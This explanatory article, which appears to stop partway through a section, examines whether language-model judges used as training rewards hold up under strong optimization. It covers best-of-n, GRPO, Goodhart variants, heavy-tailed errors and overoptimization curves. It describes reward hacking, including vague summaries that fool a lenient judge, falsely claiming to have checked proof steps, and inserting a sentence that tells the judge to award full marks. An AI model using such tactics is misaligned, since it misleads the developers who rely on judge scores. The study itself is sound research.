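# Experiments that could settle whether language-model judges survive strong optimization

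## Language models as judges of other models' work

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Given a question, another model's answer and a description of a good answer, it returns a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM-as-a-judge", or simply a judge. The model whose answers it scores is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a system whose behaviour is shaped by rewards.

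*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed language models as a substitute for human raters in grading chat assistants, because collecting human preferences takes a lot of money and labour. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts. This makes judging harder, because training changes the model in whatever direction earns higher marks. Nobody has settled whether the verdicts stay correct when that pressure is strong.

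### How a judge works

A language model needs little more than a prompt to act as a judge. A typical prompt for pointwise scoring, in which the judge rates a single response, appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It then gives the question and the response, followed by a fixed format for the reply, which requires step-by-step reasoning and then a whole-number score.

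In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a judge that scores outputs from 0 to 9. For training, they average all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of using the digit it prints. If the judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 6, the output receives a reward of 6.6, so two outputs for which the judge would print 7 can still receive different rewards.

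A pairwise judge compares two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The pairwise prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) instructs the judge to write a short comparison and then rate each output from 1 to 9. It also warns against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. These warnings address known faults, since the order of the candidates can sway a judge and judges tend to prefer text they wrote themselves.

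Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight outputs need eight separate scores but 28 comparisons. However, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, single scores may miss a fine difference between two answers and are likely to shift when someone replaces the judge with another model.

A rubric judge works from a list of written criteria and gives a yes or a no on each. In the version that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe, the prompt holds the request, the output and one criterion, and the judge replies "True" or "False". Each criterion carries a weight, positive for a desired feature and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1 like this,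 ignoring the minus signs:

score = (weights of the desired features present + weights of the faults absent) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

A language model often writes the criteria too. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer, and labels each criterion essential, important, optional or "pitfall" (for common mistakes).

A judge can work with or without a reference answer, and the difference is large. With a reference, the judge mostly compares answers. A judge that could not solve a physics problem may still recognise that an answer of 12 newtons does not match a reference of 15. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a good reference also makes verdicts more consistent and reduces the judge's preference for verbose answers. Without a reference, the judge has only its own knowledge and any guidance on quality in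 the prompt. Rubrics derived from a reference answer fall in between, because they give the judge only part of the reference and leave anything the rubric's writer omitted unchecked.

### Why developers use judges as rewards

Developers would rather check a model's answers with a program when they can. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model puts its final answer to a maths problem in a box, where a simple rule can find it, and a compiler runs its code against test cases. DeepSeek's developers prefer rules wherever possible because rules resist manipulation. But the rules rely on hand-made heuristics and can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. *VerifyBench* (2025) gives that weakness as the reason recent work has a model check answers against a reference answer instead.

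Many tasks have no such check. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, counts maths and competition coding as verifiable and the writing of a research report as non-verifiable. Zhang and colleagues also class medical consultation and creative writing as non-verifiable. A developer who wants to train on these tasks needs another source of reward, and human raters cannot read every output of a long training run.

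Developers' own papers show how the practice has moved. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team lists more than 20 tasks in its general training stage and three sources of reward for them:

- Rules, for matters such as format and explicit instructions.
- A judge with a reference answer. The team prompted an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score each response against the reference.
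- A reward model without a reference answer. This is a network that learns from human preference data to output a single number, with no written goal in its prompt.

A year later the DeepSeek developers dropped that last device. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, they now use rubrics and a "generative reward model", which reasons in text before it scores. The policy itself serves as this model, and the developers train its judging and writing together. They say that the method needs only a small set of human annotations and gives "highly robust scoring", but this description doesn't establish how much optimization the scoring can withstand.

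Training requires the judge to assess every output, so researchers choose judges partly by cost. Liu and colleagues needed four nodes of eight GPUs to train the policy and the same number to run their reasoning judges. Mahmoud and colleagues remark that weak, cheap judges remain common partly because strong ones cost substantially more. Instead of an outside judge, Zhang and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy from before training.

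### Three ways to optimize against a judge

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n outputs for the same request, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy itself, but it is good at finding rare errors in the judge. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a phrase that earns an undeserved 10. A test of the judge on 200 random outputs has an 82% chance of missing the phrase, while a developer who samples 1,000 outputs and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of drawing at least one output that contains it. Developers also use this kind of selection to build training sets. For Kimi K2, a judge compares simulated agent runs with the rubric for each task, and the good runs become training data.

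Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Most of the experiments here use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In rough outline, the policy writes a group of outputs for one request, and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so four summaries with scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 would get −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update then makes the wording of the summary that scored 7 more likely and the wording of the one that scored 3 less likely, and the process repeats with the updated policy. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 of these steps, with eight outputs per request. Because the calculation uses only the scores, it reinforces an output that got a 7 by misleading the judge as strongly as one that deserved it.

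In preference training, the judge compares two outputs for each of many requests, and the winners and losers form a dataset. An algorithm such as DPO (direct preference optimization) then raises the probability of each winner relative to its loser, compared with the starting model. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that GRPO removes the need to construct such pairs. In basic preference training, the judge makes all its choices before the policy starts to change, so training can only amplify errors already in the dataset. Developers can bring the process closer to reinforcement learning by collecting outputs from the new policy and repeating it.

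All three methods optimize more strongly with more samples, steps or rounds. Researchers often compare them on a common scale, KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began.

### Proxy score and gold measure

When a policy trains against a judge, the judge's score is a proxy score, which stands in for the quality people want. To find out whether quality rose along with the score, an experimenter needs a gold measure, a check that is kept out of the optimization. There are three kinds of gold measure.

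The cleanest test uses problems with known solutions. The experimenter withholds the solutions from the judge, then counts how many of the answers it accepted are right. This works only on tasks with known solutions, where developers need a judge least.

Human evaluation can cover open-ended tasks, but it is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental-hygiene coach, cites work in which agreement between LLM judges and humans depended on the task and the raters' expertise.

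Stronger models are usually used in place of both. Liu and colleagues treat one larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three stronger models that are not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. Its members score between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders, which is about how well human graders agree with one another. A stronger model may also miss the same flaws as the weaker one, in which case both scores rise together because neither model detects those flaws.

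*Autorubric* (2026) reports both judge scores and a separate programmatic check for a small training run. The run trained Qwen3-4B, a small policy, on about 320 prompts, with Google's gemini-3-flash-preview as the judge and about seven criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. On the validation prompts, the number of responses with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. These are all proxy scores from the judge. A more telling result comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, where the policy did no worse than before on eight of nine instruction types. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real for a short run with modest optimization.

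### A helpful summary, improved in two ways

Take an invented case. A resident pastes in the minutes of a town council meeting and types "write a helpful summary". The judge has four criteria:

- The summary states the council's decision (weight 4).
- It gives the dates and the cost (weight 3).
- It says what the council left open (weight 2).
- It asserts something that the minutes do not contain (weight −1).

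The policy's first attempt is "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs." It states the decision and contains nothing false, so it scores (4 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

After some training, the policy writes, "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge from March to June for repairs costing $2 million. It put off a decision on a replacement bus." This summary has all the desired features and scores 1.0, and it is a real improvement. The gold measure is whether the resident, given the summary, can say when the bridge closes, what the work costs and whether there will be a bus. The resident could answer none of these questions from the first attempt but can answer all three from this one, even if the answer about the bus is that nobody knows yet.

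Training might instead have led the model to write, "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs, with a set schedule and an approved budget. Some related questions remain open." A lenient judge marks the criterion on dates and cost as met because the text mentions a schedule and a budget, and does the same for the criterion on open matters. The score is again 1.0, but the resident still can't answer any of the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that real judges made this mistake, accepting broad relevance to a topic when the criterion required a precise claim.

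Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. A model can do this without intending to deceive. The vague sentence scored well, so training made it more common. It may also be easier to learn, since it fits the minutes of almost any meeting, while the honest version requires finding the right facts each time.

The rubric also has no criterion for length, so a nine-page summary could pass all four criteria even if the judge applied each one correctly. A better judge would catch this only if it also considered what "helpful" means beyond those criteria.

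### The open question

Language-model judges do well on ordinary outputs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites Zheng's finding that strong judges reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that such agreement is the usual yardstick for a judge, but it is measured on outputs that nobody selected for their scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, agreed with their panel on 83% of medical criteria when it graded the untrained policy. As they trained the policy against this judge, they tracked the criteria that it newly credited from one checkpoint to the next, and the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Liu and colleagues also found that a judge's agreement with their gold standard on a fixed test set did not accurately reflect how useful it was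 in training. High agreement on ordinary outputs therefore doesn't establish how well a judge will grade outputs selected to score high. One prediction is that judges will become good enough that strong optimization against them yields good work, and another is that enough optimization will find the errors in any judge.

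## What the two sides predict, and what would count as surviving

### The hopeful position

The hopeful prediction starts from how well language models understand requests. Earlier writers on AI risk often imagined a machine that carries out instructions literally. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, illustrated this with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about, such as a dry floor. The programmer of such a machine would have to write down everything people value, and the machine could ruin whatever the list omitted.

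In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models have made "value identification" easier than MIRI expected. This is the task of specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. He observed that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what the user meant. He wrote that people could soon ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as the function. His standard was the judgement of an average human, and he was willing to bet that models would soon meet it.

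Such a function is effectively a judge. A developer doesn't have to specify that a helpful summary is accurate, readable and reasonably short, because the model can already apply the word "helpful" as people do. Barnett also stressed that people can inspect the answers. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its understanding to grade anything.

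Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, two of the MIRI researchers whose views the essay discussed, replied in its comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a system to want what people want. Bensinger accepted that a usable function is more than understanding, but said MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett protested that his essay had explicitly ruled out the reading Yudkowsky attacked.

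Much of this dispute is about what a trained system would want, not whether a judge grades correctly. Soares came closer to the question of the judge when he denied that ordinary people can directly single out concepts that are safe to optimize hard. Another commenter agreed that GPT-4 was "pretty good" at moral judgement but thought a judge must be better when a more powerful system optimizes against it. Barnett partly conceded this, writing that a human-level specification of values might have strange bugs when a system optimizes it to the extreme. But he thought the general plan had a more than 50% chance of working for a roughly human-level AI, assuming that developers can also make the AI pursue the goal they give it.

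### The doubtful position

The skeptics' prediction can hold even if the judge understands the goal. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky derives it from the tendency of a search to select overestimates. Suppose several bidders in an auction each estimate an item's value, and their estimates are right on average. The highest bid wins, and it probably came from someone who overestimated. Similarly, someone who estimates the value of many options and picks the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated its value.

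The effect is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In Yudkowsky's example, five options are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time. Similarly, if a judge scores plain summaries accurately and long technical arguments erratically, the highest-scoring answers in a large sample will mostly be technical arguments that it overrated.

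Yudkowsky combines this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He notes that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made line count an even worse guide to productivity. He concludes that a system optimizing a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy overstates the true value, and that a wider search will find more of them.

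Yudkowsky's general answer to proposed remedies is that they can contain errors too. For instance, the judge could be instructed to "give no credit for vague claims", but if it fails to recognize some kinds of vagueness, the same search will find outputs that use them.

However, Yudkowsky also admits that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and he gives a case where the proxy keeps working. If quality and score are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest score is still the best way to get high quality. The score overstates the quality of the chosen output, but expected quality never falls as the number of outputs grows. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 outputs has a score about 3.2 standard deviations above average and an expected quality 1.6 above. With a million outputs, the figures are 4.9 and 2.4.

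Whether quality falls or merely lags behind the score depends on what goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which apply to judges as follows:

- Regressional: The score is quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.
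- Extremal: The score tracks quality in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. They give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A judge that grades ordinary reports well may likewise misgrade a report unlike any that its developers tested.
- Causal: Someone changes the measure, or something linked to it, without changing the goal. A teacher who alters grades doesn't make anyone learn more. Careful reports often have many citations, but a policy that learns to add citations needn't become careful.
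- Adversarial: Another agent with different goals exploits the measure. The standard story is that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A policy could do something similar by adding a sentence that tells the judge to award full marks.

Bell-shaped noise alone is harmless, since quality still rises, though more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if another of these mechanisms is present or the noise has far more extreme values than a bell curve allows. Regressional and extremal failures are the main danger in best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning makes causal failures possible too.

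### Whether alignment needs a judge that withstands optimization

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, agrees that nobody is likely to build a grader that withstands a powerful search, but he thinks alignment doesn't need one. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

His example is an AI meant to produce diamonds. If it cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce, a plan that fools the person suits it as well as one that works. An AI that values the diamonds themselves has no such reason to look for mistakes in anyone's estimate.

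Turner thinks rewards shape what an AI comes to value, but the AI need not value the reward itself. On this view, the grader only has to be right about situations that arise in training, rather than about every possible plan. He also thinks values can tolerate some flaws. For example, a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home can stay away from that home if he knows about the problem.

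Critics replied that Turner was comparing a flawed grader with flawless values. Developers probably can't instil exactly the right values either, and an AI with sufficiently wrong values might fight people for resources instead of manipulating a grader.

If Turner is right, a judge could fail against a strong search and still help to train a well-behaved model. But a developer who wants good research reports would have a problem even then, because training will reinforce bad reports whenever the policy produces them and the judge rewards them. Turner's argument also helps little with best-of-n when n is very large, because the developer picks the highest-scoring output regardless of what the policy values.

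### The doubtful argument, premise by premise

The argument that strong optimization will defeat a judge needs four premises:

1. The judge accepts some bad outputs.
2. The optimizer can reach them.
3. They score at least as high as honest work and are easier to reach.
4. Nobody corrects the judge in time.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 41% chance that all four are true. But the premises are connected, because a judge with many errors also has errors that are easy to reach.

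Almost everyone agrees that judges accept some bad outputs. The best argument that judges can still survive strong optimization is that a policy can't exploit every error. If a judge gives a certain bad output full marks one time in ten, at random, a policy that keeps producing it will get full marks only that often. Training can exploit only errors that recur for the same kind of output. Best-of-n can also exploit random errors, because a single lucky score is enough for an output to be selected.

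An error also does no harm if the optimizer never comes across it. A run that scores a million outputs has about a 0.1% chance of drawing an output that the policy writes once in a billion attempts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a search algorithm to construct text that a reward model would rate highly. The best string was so unnatural that a chat model would need at least 10⁵⁸⁰ attempts to write it by chance.

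Training can get around this obstacle if a series of small changes leads to the error and each change raises the score. In the council example, a slightly vague summary might earn a little more than an incomplete one, and each later batch could be vaguer still. Some errors can be reached this way, but others, like the string that Kwa and colleagues found, probably can't.

The hopeful side's strongest objection is to the claim about scores. If the judge understands the goal, excellent honest work gets the top mark and a trick can at most tie with it, so a policy that can do the work gains nothing from the trick. Yudkowsky's own example relies on a score without a low maximum. An AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness does best by making tiny molecular smiley faces, because they can vastly outnumber the smiles of happy people. On a scale from 0 to 9, a trick can't score higher than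 honest work that already earns a 9.

But the policy sometimes can't do a task honestly. A model that can't find the mistake in a proof can still learn to write that it has checked every step. The doubters should therefore expect reward hacking most often near and beyond the limits of the policy's ability. A fair test needs some tasks that the policy could do honestly, because otherwise the only way to raise the score is to fool the judge.

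Developers can also correct the judge. They can read samples, tighten the criteria, switch judges or stop training. The judge may even improve alongside the policy, as in DeepSeek's method of training both abilities together. In a debate about AI supervisors for AI planners, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly asked why the planners should become more capable while the supervisors don't. The doubters can answer that correction depends on someone noticing the error, which is hardest on tasks people can't check themselves. Each corrected judge also becomes a new target for the policy to exploit. The outcome therefore depends partly on how often developers check and how much they are willing to spend.

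### Why the tails of the error matter

In many training runs, the developer subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping that a policy close to its starting point will stay where the judge is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail completely. They write the score as a sum:

score = quality + error

The result depends on how fast the probability of very large errors shrinks as the errors grow. The error has a heavy tail if this probability eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Bell curves have light tails, while financial returns have heavy ones.

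Suppose the initial policy has an average score of zero, and p is its chance of scoring above some high threshold t. Now change the policy so that a share 10/t of its outputs score above t. This raises the average score by about 10 or more, since 10/t × t = 10. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × ln((10/t) ÷ p)

The table gives this cost, in nats, for a heavy tail with p = 1/t³ and a light tail with p = e^(−t).

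| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 9.95 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can behave as before 99.99% of the time and still gain 10 points on average, with almost no KL divergence. In fact, any gain is possible at any KL divergence above zero. If quality has a light tail, the average quality of such a policy ends up no higher than at the start, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors have the light tail instead, the same 10-point gain requires about 10 nats however rare the extreme outputs are, so a limit on KL divergence also limits what the policy can gain from errors.

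The same split appears when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, expected quality returns to the initial average as the threshold rises, because an enormous score nearly always comes from one enormous error. If the errors are light-tailed enough and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. For example, if quality and error follow the same bell curve around zero, an output with a score of 8 has an expected quality of 4, because two fairly large values are more likely than one huge one.

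Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They give a counterexample in which quality follows a standard bell curve and the judge grades very good and very bad outputs perfectly. For outputs within one standard deviation of average, its errors are light-tailed, following a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Yet a score above 6 comes from a middling output more than a million times as often as from an excellent one. Expected quality stays within one standard deviation of average, however strong the selection. A judge that scores brilliant work accurately but sometimes overrates confident, mediocre prose would have errors of this kind.

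The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with high scores and low KL divergence exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. It also can't apply directly to a judge with a fixed scale, because a score between 0 and 9 has no tail beyond 9. Kwa and colleagues note that bounded rewards prevent the catastrophic case.

For judges with a fixed scale, the ceiling on scores matters more than the tail. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs are good and get full marks, while 0.5% are bad and get full marks. A developer who keeps a full-mark output will get good work 80% of the time, and sampling more outputs won't improve this. Training could raise or lower that rate, depending on which of the two kinds of output the policy learns faster.

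Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, rated 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. This suggests light-tailed errors, at least in the range that sampling can reach. But light tails haven't been enough to keep quality from falling. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen it fall as they optimized against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality.

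### Three criteria of survival

"The judge survived" could mean at least three things:

- Net gain: The gold measure is no lower at the end of training than at the start.
- No late decline: The gold measure doesn't fall from its peak when training runs on without gold checks to tell the developer when to stop.
- Steady discrimination: The judge separates good from bad outputs of the current policy as well as it did at the start.

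Four invented training runs show how these diverge. Each starts with a policy that produces good outputs 40% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the good outputs and 15% of the bad ones, so its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 75 percentage points.

| Run | Good outputs at step 400 | Good outputs at step 1,200 | Accepted by the judge at step 1,200 | Discrimination at step 1,200 |
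|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall | 70% | 55% | 88% | 15 points |
| Improving but fooled | 65% | 75% | 89% | 25 points |
| Collapse | 50% | 30% | 38% | 75 points |
| Sound judge | 65% | 85% | 80% | 77 points |

The rise-and-fall run has a net gain, but the developer would have done better to stop at step 400. They could have learned this only from a gold measure, because the judge's acceptance rate ended far above the initial 45%. A developer who uses gold checks to stop at the peak has shown that the judge and the checks work together, but that method can't be used on tasks without such checks.

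In the run that improves while the judge is fooled, quality hasn't fallen yet, but the judge now accepts 70% of bad outputs, up from 15%. It therefore offers little protection if the policy starts producing more of them. Discrimination can give an early warning here that the other two criteria don't give.

In the collapse, quality falls although the judge still grades as well as before. The judge's acceptance rate falls with the quality, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in an unstable training algorithm. An experimenter who didn't measure how well the judge discriminates between good and bad outputs might blame the judge.

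The sound judge passes all three tests but accepts fewer outputs than the judges in the first two runs, so someone who compared only the proxy scores would rank it third.

A judge's discrimination may fall even if training hasn't exploited the judge at all, because an improving policy stops making obvious mistakes and its remaining bad outputs may be harder to recognise. To separate this effect from exploitation, an experimenter could have the same judge grade equally subtle mistakes from a model that never trained against it. If the judge catches those but misses the trained policy's mistakes, training has probably exploited its weaknesses.

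A net gain in quality is enough for a developer who can check quality and stop optimizing in time. The larger hope, that a written goal and a judge can replace human checking, also requires that quality not decline late in optimization. To support a claim that the judge would withstand stronger optimization in the future, the judge's ability to tell better outputs from worse ones must hold steady as optimization proceeds.

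### What each side should count against itself

The hopeful side should concede defeat if the gold measure falls while the proxy score rises, provided that the judge is strong, the goal is carefully written and the policy can do the tasks honestly. The failure of a weak judge would be much weaker evidence. If each new generation of judges lasts longer but still fails, that would also count against the hope that better judges alone will solve the problem. Barnett's narrower claim could still hold in that case, because his standard is human judgement, and human raters might fail just as early under the same optimization pressure.

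The doubters should count it as evidence against their view if quality keeps rising and the judge's discrimination holds steady through a run much longer than developers normally use, with nobody correcting the judge. They could always reply that more optimization would have broken the judge, and no finite experiment can rule that out. For the result to count, they need to say beforehand how much optimization they expect a judge to withstand.

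Turner expects a grader to have errors that a determined search could find, so finding them that way is consistent with his view. The evidence would count against it if policies regularly drifted into those errors during ordinary training, because the judge would then be wrong about the outputs that shape what a model learns.

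## How optimization strength is measured, and the curve found for reward models

Testing a forecast that a judge will fail under strong optimization requires measuring optimization strength. Researchers use four measures: the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the number of training steps, the number of outputs the judge has scored, and the proxy score the policy has reached. The best-known curve in this field uses KL divergence, but it describes reward models and may not fit language-model judges.

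### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

KL divergence compares how likely the optimized policy is to write an output with how likely the initial policy was to write it. If π is the optimized policy and π₀ the initial one, then

KL = the average of ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) over outputs y that the optimized policy writes

Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. An output that has become about 2.7 times as likely contributes one nat.

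Suppose a policy writes vague summaries 10% of the time and specific ones 90% of the time. Training makes the two equally common and changes nothing else. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9), or 0.51 nats. If the policy ends up writing only vague summaries, the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

For best-of-n, experimenters usually skip the probabilities and use a formula:

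KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking every output the policy might write by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest-scoring of n random outputs falls at rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average value of ln u for that output. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

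| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

Beyond small values of n, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats of KL divergence, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to move far from the initial policy.

The formula is only an upper bound, though experimenters often treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing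 with n.

The formula is accurate when each possible output is rare and scores never tie. Any given long text is rare enough, but a judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 9 produces many ties. If a tenth of all outputs earn a 9 and the developer picks among them at random, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however large n is.

### Steps, judged outputs and proxy score

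Training steps are easy to count, but each step applies more optimization when the learning rate is higher or the batch is larger. Step counts are therefore comparable only between runs with similar settings.

The number of judged outputs measures how many chances the optimizer had to find an error in the judge, and indicates roughly what the run cost. Best-of-1,000 on one request uses 1,000 judged outputs. A GRPO run of 1,200 steps, with 100 requests per step and eight outputs per request, uses 960,000. But the count doesn't measure how far the policy moved.

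The optimizer directly raises the proxy score, but that score comes from the judge under test, so an 8 from a lenient judge may reflect less optimization than an 8 from a strict one. The score also can't reflect further optimization once the policy reaches the top of the scale.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization strength because it counts changes that have nothing to do with the score. If a policy begins 1% of its summaries with "Certainly!" and training makes it begin all of them that way, this change alone adds 4.6 nats. A small, targeted change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL divergence.

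A rare error shows how these measures differ. Suppose the judge wrongly scores one output in a million above all the others. Best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of drawing such an output, and best-of-a-million has a 63% chance. A policy that produces only such outputs has a KL divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, from the original policy.

A policy that writes the fooling output half the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only 6.2 nats, about the same as best-of-1,350. Yet best-of-1,350 draws the fooling output about once in 740 attempts. A plot against KL divergence would put the two at the same point, though the policy fools the judge hundreds of times as often. The number of judged outputs explains the difference. The optimizer needs about a million of them on average to find the error, unless a series of smaller changes leads there sooner. Once training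 has found it, the policy can repeat it without searching again, whereas best-of-n has to find it again for every request.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues found

Later work usually starts from the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of outputs from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

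The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the gold score, Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as a measure of distance. They set the initial policy's score to zero and fitted two curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Broadly, α measures how much early optimization helps, and β how quickly the benefit wears off.

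Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
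| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or an n of about 1,400. It returns to its starting level at 25 nats, which would take roughly 200 billion samples per request. A developer who uses best-of-n might therefore waste a lot of computation without the gold score ever falling below its starting level.

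Nothing comparable slows reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, its curve peaks at about 20 nats. The peak's position is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If a better proxy lowers β by a sixth, the peak moves from 20 nats to about 55, while the same improvement moves a best-of-n peak outward by only 44%. An experimenter who estimates the coefficients from the early part of a run could therefore misjudge the peak badly.

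Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to 60,000 outputs and found that it still fit. They are less confident in the form for reinforcement learning near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

One of the paper's examples shows that the gold model can also misjudge answers, which the averages hide. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten outputs, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top choice was a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, higher than the gold score for the right answer. The curve measures how far the scores of two reward models diverge, and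 a curve based on human ratings might peak somewhere else.

### Policy size, KL penalties and retraining

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. Its gold score started higher and rose less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

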